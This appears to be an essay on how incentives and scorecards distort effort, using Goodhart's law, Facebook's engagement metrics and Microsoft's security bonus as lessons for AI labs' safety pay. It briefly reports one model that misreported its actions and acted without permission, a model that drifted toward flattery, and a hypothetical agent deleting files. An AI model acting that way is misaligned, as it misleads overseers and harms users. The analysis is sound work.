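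A month later, OpenAI did cancel a launch. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

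In 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception, among other problems, as grounds for blocking a launch. Its decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, in part because the model lied, is the best evidence that the promise had force. But this was a fairly easy case. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so customers already had a strong new model. Businesses also don't want an agent that misreports its work or uses their accounts without permission. Safety and commercial interests were therefore at least partly aligned, which they may not be when a model flatters its users.

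An outside test of ChatGPT produced less favourable results than OpenAI's own tests. In August, OpenAI reported strong results on new tests of how its models treat teenagers, including a rise from 0.635 to 0.808 on eating disorders. In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These findings could both be correct, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall short of a child-safety group's standards.

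### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook tried to replace a crude growth metric with a better one. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between people over passive viewing. He said the change was meant to improve users' well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen later leaked to *The Wall Street Journal* show that staff were also worried about a decline in comments and other activity.

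Facebook used a points system to measure how "meaningful" interactions were. According to the *Journal*'s 2021 reporting, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. The feed favoured posts that Facebook predicted would score well. An angry argument produces many long comments, so it could score higher than a pleasant photograph that people only liked.

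Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were posting more outrage because it spread better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the change to Facebook's algorithm. The researchers also found that false, toxic and violent material was especially common among reshared posts.

Staff proposed removing the extra weight that Facebook gave to posts it expected people to reshare in long chains. Zuckerberg accepted this for political and health content in 2020, but according to an internal memo, he would not extend it further if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI). Facebook had adopted this metric to protect users, but a drop in it was now a reason to reject a protection. Facebook replied that any ranking system can promote some objectionable content, and that political division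 in the United States had been growing for decades before it adopted MSI.

In September 2020, Facebook made another fix by cutting the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. *The Washington Post* reported from the leaked documents that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity did not fall. Staff had argued for years about the supposed trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active, and a trial could have settled it much sooner.

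### The trials of 2026

Meta, Facebook's parent company, had to defend its growth goals before a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026. A young woman identified as K.G.M. argued that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Her lawyer showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg's list of company goals included a 12 per cent increase in time spent. A later internal document set out "milestones" for Instagram, with daily use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026.

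Zuckerberg testified that Meta had stopped giving teams goals for time spent, and that senior managers used the milestones to check how the company was doing, not as targets for staff. Even if that is right, a team that knows its managers are tracking time spent may behave much as it would with a formal target, as the Amazon employees who ran up their token use did.

In March, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. A separate jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Meta disputed both verdicts and said it would appeal. The Los Angeles award was tiny for a company of Meta's size, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and a long run of losses could make time-spent goals expensive enough for managers to notice. That cost would come very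 late, though, because the jury was judging product decisions Meta had made years earlier, when K.G.M. was a child.

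## Why a rewarded measure distorts effort

Staff at Facebook and OpenAI worked on what their companies measured. Without intending to, they built products that spread anger, in Facebook's case, and flattered people in distress, in OpenAI's. Management scholars and economists have studied this pattern since the 1970s, and their theories help predict when a safety measure would correct the distortion and when it would only add another.

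### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updated from a 1975 article) collects cases in which organisations reward behaviour they don't want. One insurance company hoped its staff would pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the company paid too little but often kept quiet when it paid too much, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

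The company's annual raises made this worse. Outstanding workers got 5 per cent, nearly everyone else got 4, and people guilty of gross negligence got 3. But anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. The company got good attendance instead of the good work it hoped for. In scorecard terms, work quality had a small weight and attendance was a gate.

Kerr's other examples include companies that hope for quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects", and companies that hope to hear bad news early but reward good news, true or not. Both could happen at an AI lab in the week before a launch.

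These cases are anecdotes, and some have other explanations. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding a person mentally incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 completed cases in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees may have influenced the psychiatrists, but perhaps most of the people really were incapacitated.

Kerr blames bad reward systems partly on managers' liking for simple numbers and visible results, and suggests hypocrisy as another cause. A company that talks about safety but rewards growth may be getting what its leaders want. A better safety measure won't help in that case, because the same leaders would have to adopt it and give it weight.

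### Several tasks and one bonus

Kerr advised managers to reward the behaviour they want, but some behaviour is too hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides her time between several tasks. A teacher, for example, can spend an hour on basic skills, which raise test scores, or on curiosity and creative thinking, which mostly don't. If the school pays for test scores, she has a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

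In the model, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the tasks competing for the same time get harder to measure. Sometimes a flat wage is best, even if the company can measure one task well and workers respond strongly to money.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and a completion date is easy to check. With a bonus, the builder would save time by taking less care, which a homeowner can't measure well. Buyers of commercial buildings often do include such incentives, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because these buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily. An AI lab's launch date is more like the homeowner's completion date, because everyone can see whether the team met it but few people can see how carefully the team worked.

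The proof that a flat wage is best assumes that the job is worthless if the unmeasured task is not done. It also assumes that workers will do a certain amount of work for a flat wage and divide their time as the employer asks. This second assumption would fail at a lab whose staff would do no safety work without a bonus.

A company can encourage a task by rewarding it or by cutting the rewards for whatever competes with it. If it can't measure the task at all, it can only cut the competing rewards. It can also divide the work, so that some people do the easily measured tasks for strong bonuses while others do the rest for a flatter wage. This division supports the proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash, and suggests that a lab should not also give them growth work.

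*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) examines pay based on a measure that stands in for the company's real objective. Such pay generally falls short of the ideal, even if the worker doesn't mind risk, and how well it works depends on how the measure relates to the objective. The actions that raise the measure must also serve the objective, so it isn't enough for the two to rise and fall together. For example, the most careful teams at a lab may also report the most safety flaws. But if the lab starts paying for each reported flaw, an engineer will earn more by finding forty trivial flaws than by spending a month on a serious one.

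A manager who knows the work can see that the serious flaw matters more and adjust the bonus. Staff then have to trust the manager, because a court can't easily enforce a promise to reward good judgement. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) showed in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that better numbers can justify giving the manager's judgement more weight, because they make the working relationship more valuable and so give the company more to lose by breaking its promise.

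### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy to help them control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that seemed to have the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

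The economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference that any regular statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern later reworded it into the popular version about a measure that becomes a target.

Goodhart also points out that the authorities who set a target want to claim success, so they may do nothing when they notice manipulation. A lab's board could face the same temptation. If it has told investors that the company met its safety targets, it will not want to find out that the staff cheated.

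According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart did. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt the number and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Both happened in some American police departments that were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Some officers didn't record complaints until they had solved the crime, which made the figures wrong. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, so the pressure distorted justice as well as the figures.

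### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur at an AI lab, often together.

**Regressional** failure comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the highest scorers will tend to be lucky as well as good. Suppose a lab tests 20 equally safe versions of a chatbot, each of which gives 30 harmful answers per test on average. By luck alone, the lowest count will be about 20. The lab will release that version, mistakenly believing it is a third safer than the others.

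*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, suggests that this kind of failure is the easiest to overcome. A lab that knows how noisy its test is can discount the winning version's score. That corrects the lab's expectations, but the lab still doesn't know which version is safest.

**Extremal** failure happens when people push a measure beyond the range in which it used to track the goal. Among ordinary chatbot answers, the ones users like are probably better in general. But when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, the model moved towards flattery, which pleases people without helping them. Such a change may be impossible to predict from the earlier data, because they contain few extreme cases.

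El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether pushing a measure too far is useless or harmful depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If huge errors are common enough, searching for the highest score mostly finds those errors, and further searching can make the true result worse.

**Causal** failure occurs when a manager acts on a correlation without knowing what causes it. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on AI tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Munis quotes Bosworth's advice: "Keep doing it. No limit." The tokens may well have helped, but if talented engineers use more tokens because they have more good ideas, telling an average engineer to use more will raise the bill much more than the output. A lab could make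 the same mistake with safety if it noticed that careful teams report many near misses and then ordered every team to report ten a month.

**Adversarial** failure requires someone with a different goal. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The Meta employees who left AI agents running to climb the token leaderboard did much the same thing. The top user reportedly used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 108,000 per second, which Munis estimates could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. That user may have had many agents doing useful work, but the leaderboard would look the same if they were doing nothing useful.

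*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the classification's adversarial category is very broad and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. The distinctions are still useful because the failures have different remedies. Running a test on more users reduces noise, for example, but it won't stop someone from leaving out the hard questions.

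### A model of growth, safety and cosmetic work

A small model in the spirit of Holmstrom and Milgrom's shows how the weights on a scorecard interact. A manager at a lab chooses how much effort to put into growth (g), real safety work (s) and cosmetic work (m). Cosmetic work raises the safety score without making the product safer, for example by repeating tests that the model is sure to pass. The lab can't tell it from real safety work, so it pays for the sum of the two:

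Pay = w_g·g + w_s·(s + m)

Here w_g and w_s are the rewards for each unit of growth and of measured safety. Effort has a cost to the manager in time and strain:

Cost = ½(g² + s²) + k·g·s + ½·c·m²

The squares mean that each extra unit of a task is harder than the last. The number k, between 0 and 1, measures how much growth work and safety work interfere with each other. The number c measures how hard it is to fake safety.

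The manager chooses the efforts that make pay minus cost as large as possible. If she does some of all three kinds of work, the last unit of each must earn exactly what it costs her:

- for growth, w_g = g + k·s
- for real safety, w_s = s + k·g
- for cosmetic work, w_s = c·m

The last equation gives m = w_s/c. Solving the other two together gives s = (w_s − k·w_g)/(1 − k²) and g = (w_g − k·w_s)/(1 − k²). She therefore does real safety work only if w_s is greater than k·w_g. Otherwise, she does none and sets g equal to w_g. She would gain w_s from the first unit of safety work but lose k·w_g, because she is already busy with growth.

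The table uses k = 0.5. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| Growth reward (w_g) | Safety reward (w_s) | Cost of faking (c) | Growth effort | Real safety effort | Cosmetic effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

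With a safety reward of 0.1, the lab gets no real safety work. Its safety score is still 0.10, all of it cosmetic, so the lab may think the reward is having a modest effect. The product head whose bonus was 70 per cent growth and 10 per cent safety would likewise do no real safety work. With k = 0.5, her safety weight would have to exceed 35 per cent before she did any.

Raising the safety reward to 0.6 increases the score to 0.73, but more than four-fifths of that score comes from cosmetic work. If the lab then makes faking ten times as hard, cosmetic work falls to 0.06 and the score drops to 0.19, although the product is as safe as before. A board that watched only the score would conclude that safety had collapsed. In this model, making faking harder doesn't produce any more real safety work, but it does give the lab a more accurate picture of safety. In practice, it might also free some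 of the time that people spend on faking.

Cutting the growth reward from 1 to 0.4 raises real safety effort from 0.13 to 0.53 without adding any cosmetic work. But growth effort falls from 0.93 to 0.13, which few companies would accept. The lab could get the same real safety effort by leaving the growth reward at 1 and raising the safety reward to 0.9. This would preserve much more growth but increase cosmetic work by half. The larger safety reward looks better if cosmetic work only wastes time, but the weaker growth reward may be worth the lost growth if a falsely high score could lead the lab to launch a dangerous model.

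For a founder with $21 billion in shares, w_g is so large that no ordinary bonus could exceed k·w_g.

The result also depends heavily on k. If different people do growth and safety work, so that k is zero for each of them, even a reward of 0.1 produces 0.1 units of real safety effort. If the two kinds of work help each other, as when a test for data leaks also makes the product easier to sell to banks, k can be negative. Rewarding growth then increases safety effort too, so a lab may not need a separate reward for the kinds of safety that customers pay for.

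### People who care about safety without pay

The manager in the model cares only about money and effort. Real people often care about doing their job well, and many researchers join AI labs because they worry about AI's dangers. Kerr accepts that some people do good work without a formal reward, but calls their employer "only a fortunate bystander".

Suppose the manager values each unit of real safety work as if someone paid her 0.6 for it. With w_g = 1 and no safety bonus, she does 0.13 units of real safety work and no cosmetic work. Someone who didn't care about safety would need a bonus of 0.6 to do as much real safety work. If the lab adds a bonus of 0.1, her real safety work doubles to 0.27 units. Small rewards can therefore matter for people who already care enough to do some safety work.

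Pay can also weaken the motive people already had, which economists call crowding out. In an experiment in Israel, day-care centres started to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but came to see the fine as a price for the extra time. Lateness did not return to its old level after the centres removed the fine.

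If the bonus of 0.1 halved the value the manager placed on safety, from 0.6 to 0.3, her total reason to do safety work would fall to 0.4. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so she would stop doing any real safety work, even though the lab had paid for a safety measure.

Parents paying a small fine are in a very different situation from engineers working on dangerous technology, so a safety bonus might not have this effect at a lab. It might even strengthen people's motivation by showing that the company takes safety seriously. The risk seems greatest when the bonus is small and the measure is easy to fake, because staff may then conclude that the company cares more about a good score than a safe product.

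Pay is also only one way to influence people. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to the research that followed Kerr, criticizes much of it for treating measurement and bonuses as sufficient and neglecting the other methods companies use. A lab can also choose whom to hire and promote, and give safety staff enough time and computing power to do their work.

### Rare events

The model also assumes that safety work raises a score every year. A lab could instead pay a bonus that the manager loses only if a catastrophe happens. Cosmetic work would then earn her nothing, because it doesn't prevent catastrophes. But if each unit of real safety work lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and w_g = 1, the bonus would have to be more than 50, compared with growth pay of 1, before she did any safety work, because 1 per cent of 50 is the threshold of 0.5.

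Most people dislike pay that depends on luck and want extra money for accepting it, so a company should reward a result less strongly if it is noisy. For a task that doesn't compete with others, Holmstrom and Milgrom give the best reward as B/(1 + r·C·σ²), where B is the value to the company of one more unit of effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, C is how fast extra effort gets harder, and σ² is the amount of noise. If B, r and C are all 1, the best reward is 0.5 when the noise is 1 and 0.1 when it is 9.

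This strengthens the case for rewarding leading indicators instead, though staff can fake those.

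## Balanced scorecards and what managers do with them

A lab that ties pay to leading indicators of safety will soon have several of them, alongside its measures of growth. Someone then has to combine these figures into one judgement of a manager and one bonus. Companies have used balanced scorecards for this since the 1990s, and researchers have studied how evaluators use them.

### Kaplan and Norton's scorecard

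Robert Kaplan, an accounting professor, and David Norton, a consultant, introduced the idea in *The Balanced Scorecard* (1992), after a year-long project with 12 companies. They wanted managers to look at a business from four perspectives, each with a handful of measures. The financial perspective covers how shareholders see the company, and the customer perspective covers how buyers see it. The internal perspective covers what the company must do well, and the innovation and learning perspective covers whether it can keep improving.

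None of the four perspectives is devoted to people who are neither shareholders nor customers. Using the original scorecard, a lab would track harm to strangers from other people's use of its model only if it listed preventing such harm among the things it must do well. Kaplan and Norton later included regulation and social effects among the internal processes.

They argued that financial results show the effects of past decisions, while the other measures drive future results. Seeing all the measures together should also reveal when a manager has improved one at the expense of another. For example, a company can bring products to market faster by managing development better or by releasing only products that barely differ from the old ones, and speed alone doesn't distinguish the two. An AI lab could also launch faster by testing less, and a scorecard with both launch dates and unfinished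 tests would show that.

Kaplan and Norton knew that operational improvements might not lead to later profit. They describe an electronics company that cut its defect rate by 90% in three years and delivered far more orders on time, while its share price fell by two-thirds. They thought this meant the company had the wrong strategy or had failed to exploit its improvements.

Banker, Potter and Srinivasan (2000) followed 18 hotels in one chain for 72 months and found that higher guest satisfaction predicted better financial results later. Both satisfaction and profits improved after the chain added non-financial measures to its managers' bonus plan. But an AI lab's measures of catastrophic risk may never predict its profits, in which case a board that kept only the measures that predict profit would drop them.

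### Shared measures and special ones

Lipe and Salterio (2000) tested how people read a scorecard in a paper also titled *The Balanced Scorecard*. They asked 58 MBA students to play a senior executive at a clothing company and rate the managers of two divisions, one selling clothes to teenagers and the other selling work uniforms. Each division's scorecard had 16 measures, four for each perspective. Eight of the measures appeared on both scorecards, and the other eight reflected the division's own strategy.

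The students received different versions of the results. The researchers varied whether the teenage division or the uniform division did better on the common measures, and did the same for the unique measures. The students' ratings changed with which division led on the common measures. The unique measures made up half the scorecard, but changing which division led on them had no detectable effect on the ratings.

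Common measures make it easier to compare two managers, which is a sensible reason to rely on them but doesn't justify ignoring the unique measures completely. The participants were students with nothing at stake. An executive who had worked with both divisions would know more about what the unique measures meant, but she would also have less time and perhaps a dozen managers to rate.

If lab executives behave like the students, they will compare product teams on growth rather than safety, because every team has revenue, users and costs, while the most important safety measures differ between teams. A chatbot team's might be how often the model gives harmful answers to people in a crisis, while a coding team's might be how often its agent deletes files without permission.

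Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004) repeated the exercise and found two ways to reduce the bias. They told some participants that they would have to justify their ratings to a superior, and gave others a report from an outside party vouching for the quality of the measures. Either change led participants to use the unique measures more.

### A bank that let supervisors decide

*Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, 2003) studied real bonuses at a large financial services firm. The firm had adopted a scorecard for its branch managers with six categories, including financial results, customer satisfaction, internal controls and the management of people. The plan left the weights to supervisors, who looked at the measures and rated each manager. These ratings determined the bonuses.

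The researchers compared the ratings with the measures to see what the supervisors had rewarded. Supervisors had given most of the weight to financial results. They changed their criteria from one quarter to the next and used factors that were not on the scorecard. They also ignored some measures that predicted a branch's later financial performance and rewarded others that did not predict any outcome the bank wanted.

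Unstated weights allow this. Suppose a manager at a lab scores 120 on growth and 70 on safety, where 100 means on target. If the two count equally, her overall score is 95 and she has missed her target. If growth counts for 80 per cent, her score is 110 and she has beaten it. A supervisor who likes her, or who needs her next launch, can choose the weights after seeing the results, without falsifying any figures.

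Many branch managers complained of favouritism and said they didn't know what they had to do to earn a bonus. The bank eventually replaced the scorecard with a formula based only on revenue. This is one firm's experience, but it suggests a danger for a lab that bases bonuses partly on vague safety criteria. When staff object to the vagueness, the lab will keep the measures that are easiest to defend, which are the measures of growth.

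Discretion also tends to make ratings too generous and too close together. Bol (2011) found this at a Dutch financial company, especially when finding out more would have taken supervisors effort or when they had a strong relationship with the employee. The generosity seemed to do no harm and may have made staff feel fairly treated. But employees improved less where supervisors bunched the ratings together, presumably because better work earned little more than worse work.

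Scorecards may still be useful. Griffith and Neely (2009) studied a distribution company that introduced scorecard-based pay in the branches of one division, using another division without it as a comparison. The scheme had some effect on performance, but mostly in branches with experienced managers. An experienced manager may know which actions improve several measures at once. AI labs are young and promote people quickly, so they may have few managers with this kind of experience in safety.

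### Jensen's objection

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen argued that a company with many goals and no stated trade-off between them has no goal at all. A manager can't maximise both profit and market share, because beyond some point one can rise only if the other falls. If nobody tells her how much of one to give up for the other, she has to guess, and even careful superiors can't hold her to account, because almost any choice improves something on the list. Jensen complained that scorecards leave managers in this position because they provide no overall score.

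Jensen's remedy was a single goal, the long-run market value of the company. He accepted that a scorecard could help managers understand what creates that value, but he did not want companies to use it to judge or pay managers.

Defenders of the scorecard reply that its goals were always meant to be connected. Kaplan and Norton's measures are supposed to form a chain in which better training improves the work, better work pleases customers, and pleased customers bring in money. The chain ends with the long-run financial goal, as Jensen wanted. Defenders can also say that "maximise long-run value" gives a branch manager little idea of what to do each day, and that weighing several aims is a manager's job.

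This is a reasonable defence for an ordinary business but a weak one for a lab's safety measures, which don't all lead to profit. Jensen's remedy fails there too. He recognised that maximising a company's value serves society only if the company bears the costs it imposes on others. He left governments to deal with the exceptions, such as a launch that gains shareholders $30 billion but costs outsiders $100 billion.

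His diagnosis still applies, but a lab can address it by publishing the weights on its goals, without adopting his remedy. Published weights combine several goals into one score and make the trade-off between them explicit. In the product head's bonus described earlier, with 70 per cent for growth and 10 per cent for safety, losing one point of the growth score reduces the bonus as much as losing seven points of the safety score. A board that had to put that ratio in writing might decide that it disagreed with it. Boards may avoid stating weights partly because, without them, they can tell investors that growth comes first and tell the public that safety does.

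### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft has stated both a priority and the weights, and the two are very different. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems. In January 2024, Microsoft reported that Russian hackers had broken into its executives' email. That April, a government review board blamed the company's security culture for the 2023 attack. In May 2024, the company announced that security would come before all other product features. Bell wrote in *Security above all else* that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff facing a trade-off between security and another priority to "do security".

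That summer, the company said a third of the individual part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on security, with an outside review before the board settled the payments. It also made security a "core priority" for every employee, so staff had to discuss it with their managers in performance reviews.

Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, which sets out executive pay, shows that a third of the individual part of the bonus is a small share of total pay. The individual part, which the company calls operational, makes up 30 per cent of Nadella's annual cash bonus, so from the 2025 financial year security had a weight of 10 per cent. For the other top executives, the operational part is half of the bonus and security's weight is about 17 per cent. The cash bonus is itself a small part of their pay. Nadella's target bonus is $7.5 million, while the target value of his annual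 share award is $50 million.

The table shows how much of his pay for 2025 would depend on each measure if every result were exactly on target. Each share award depends on three years of results, so one year's results determine a third of each of three awards, which together come to about $50 million. The figures leave out his salary of $2.5 million and any change in the share price.

| Measure | Nadella's pay at target |
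|---|---|
| Growth in revenue from Azure and other cloud services | $17.5 million |
| Growth in other Microsoft cloud revenue | $17.5 million |
| Growth in consumer services revenue | $7.5 million |
| Growth in Xbox content and services revenue | $7.5 million |
| Company revenue | $2.6 million |
| Company operating income | $2.6 million |
| Security | $0.75 million |
| Products, customers and stakeholders | $0.75 million |
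| Culture | $0.75 million |

Microsoft had declared security its top priority, yet ten times as much of its chief executive's pay depended on Xbox revenue as on security. Microsoft also raises or lowers the chief executive's share awards according to how its shareholders' returns compare with those of other large companies. The best result increases the payout by half, which would add $25 million to a $50 million award. That is more than 30 times the target payment for security.

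#### The security score

Microsoft's board rates each operational category from 0 to 200 per cent of target. For 2025, it gave Nadella 140 per cent on security, so his security payment was $1.05 million (10 per cent of $7.5 million, multiplied by 1.4). Windows Central gives his total pay that year as $96.5 million, so a security score of zero would have reduced his pay by about 1.1 per cent.

In practice, the score is unlikely to be near zero. In 2024, the year of the government's criticism, the board still gave Nadella 150, 160 and 145 per cent in his three categories. In 2025, when security was a separate category, the three scores again averaged 151.67 per cent. By contrast, scores on the measures that Microsoft calculates by formula vary widely. Payouts on the six measures behind its 2022 share awards ranged from 51 per cent of target, for use of its Teams software, to 191 per cent, for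 Windows sales to computer makers.

A measure's influence on pay depends on how much its score varies as well as on its weight. If the security score only moves between 140 and 160 per cent, the difference between a bad year and a good one is worth $150,000 to Nadella, or less than 0.2 per cent of his pay. This is the bunching that Bol found, though two years are too few to be sure of the pattern, and Nadella may have deserved high marks in both.

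The published reasons for the 140 per cent don't show whether he deserved the score. Microsoft cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers devoted to security, "quantifiable progress" in all six areas of the plan, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. The number of engineers measures effort rather than results, and the hospital work was charitable. Bell's announced plan had targets that outsiders could check, such as protecting 100 per cent of user accounts with phishing-resistant sign-in methods. The explanation of the score doesn't include the share of these targets that Microsoft had met or any outside reviewer's conclusions.

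#### When security did lower his bonus

Microsoft's board has cut Nadella's bonus over security once, at his request and outside the bonus formula. His results for 2024 entitled him to $10.66 million, but he asked for less because he felt personally accountable for how much the company's security still had to change. The board paid him $5.2 million.

That reduction of $5.46 million was about five times what he received for the whole security measure a year later. Even if the new formula had applied in 2024, a security score of zero could not have cut his pay by that much. This complicates the lesson from the bank, where supervisors used their discretion to weaken the non-financial measures, because the board used its discretion to make a safety failure count for more. But the board did so only because he suggested the cut himself, after it had rated his performance well above target in every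 category.

Nadella's total pay rose in 2025, then fell by about 6 per cent in 2026, to $90.6 million. *Microsoft nominates Stripe’s Collison to its board and trims Nadella’s pay* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a 5 per cent drop in Xbox content revenue had reduced his cash bonus. Gaming was the only division to miss its targets, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*. The security score, by contrast, had not lowered his pay in its first year.

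Microsoft was working on security before any executive could earn money under the new plan. When Bell announced the pay change, the company had already removed 730,000 old or substandard applications from its systems. Senior leaders were to review progress every week and the board every quarter. Public criticism and the fear of losing government customers were probably stronger motives than $1 million for an executive who earns more than $90 million. The weekly reviews may have mattered more than the bonus, and a lab could copy them with little effort. A lab should not treat the existence of a security bonus as evidence that security outweighs growth in its executives' pay.

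### Facebook's social-issues bonus

In February 2019, Zuckerberg told Facebook staff that their bonuses would depend partly on progress on the major social issues facing the company and the internet, including false news, hate speech and election interference. Until then, the company part of the bonus had rewarded goals such as user growth and product improvements.

At Facebook, an employee's bonus was her salary multiplied by a target percentage, a factor for her own performance and a factor for the company's. Progress on social issues affected only the company factor, alongside goals such as building new products and supporting businesses that advertised on the platform. The company's filings on executive pay listed no weights for these goals. The directors looked at the half-year as a whole and chose a percentage for the company factor.

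Such a scheme gives an individual almost no reason to change her work. Suppose an engineer has a target bonus of $20,000, and poor progress on social issues lowers the company factor by five percentage points. She loses $1,000, but so does everyone else on the same pay, and in a company of more than 40,000 people her own work could hardly have made the difference. If her project raises user activity, however, her manager can see it and raise her individual factor. She also faces Jensen's problem, because nobody has told her how much user activity to give up for a given amount of social progress.

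One decision, made when the bonus plan had been in force for almost two years, suggests that Facebook still put its old measures first. *The New York Times* reported in November 2020 that the company had trained a model to recognise posts that users would consider "bad for the world" and had tested showing fewer of them. The change reduced such posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company then approved a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

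Because the social issues goal had no weight or separate score, outsiders can't tell whether it ever raised or lowered a Facebook bonus. The goal was also easy to redefine. In January 2025, the company, now called Meta, ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on what people could post. Zuckerberg presented this as a return to free expression. The goal's wording would have let executives count catching more false posts as progress in 2019 and catching fewer as progress in 2025.

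### What a lab's scorecard would need

A lab's scorecard should have few measures. If 16 measures share a bonus equally, each has a weight of about 6 per cent, and a manager can fail any one of them and still earn most of the bonus. An executive can follow only about three or four safety measures. Staff will neglect what a short list leaves out, as the multitask model predicts, so the lab would have to review the list often and keep watching the other figures without tying bonuses to them.

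The safety measures should also be comparable across teams, or executives are likely to ignore them. A lab can use different tests for different products and report each result as a percentage of that product's limit. Suppose it allows a chatbot no more than 10 seriously harmful answers in every 100,000 test conversations, and a coding agent no more than two unauthorised actions in every 10,000 tasks. If the chatbot gives eight such answers, it has used 80 per cent of its limit. If the agent takes three such actions, it is at 150 per cent. An executive can then see which team has the worse problem, though the comparison depends heavily on who sets the limits.

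The board should state the weights before the year begins, both in dollars and as a percentage of total pay, including stock. Microsoft's security bonus, for example, is both "a third of the individual evaluation" and "1.1 per cent of total pay". The lab should also publish past years' scores so that staff can see whether a bad safety result has ever reduced anyone's pay.

Discretion is harder to limit because people can game a fixed formula when they know exactly what it measures, and the formula can't account for a failure that nobody foresaw. But supervisors who have discretion tend to go back to relying on financial results. One compromise is to let the board lower a bonus for a safety failure that the formula missed, but never raise a safety score above what the formula gives. Anyone who departs from the formula would have to explain why in writing to someone outside the chain of command,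 since people use more of a scorecard's measures when they expect to defend their ratings. The board could then make a cut like Nadella's without the chief executive asking for it.

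## ESG targets in executive pay

Hundreds of large companies already base their executives' pay on both financial and non-financial measures. Their ESG targets include injury rates, carbon emissions and staff diversity. Like many safety measures at an AI lab, these targets often protect people other than shareholders, and meeting them can cost shareholders money.

### How a target enters a pay plan

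Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, examined the pay disclosures of every company in the S&P 500 for the 2023 season. They found ESG targets at 315 companies, or 63 per cent. Of these, 304 put the targets in the annual bonus and only 48 put them in long-term share awards, although long-term awards made up 72 per cent of the average chief executive's pay and the bonus 18 per cent.

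Many companies use a formula to calculate the ESG part of a bonus. In one of Badawi and Bartlett's examples, an executive has a target bonus of $2 million, and a fifth of it is split equally between an emissions target and a diversity target. She meets the first, which pays 100 per cent, and beats the second by half, which pays 150 per cent. The ESG part of her bonus comes to $500,000 instead of $400,000.

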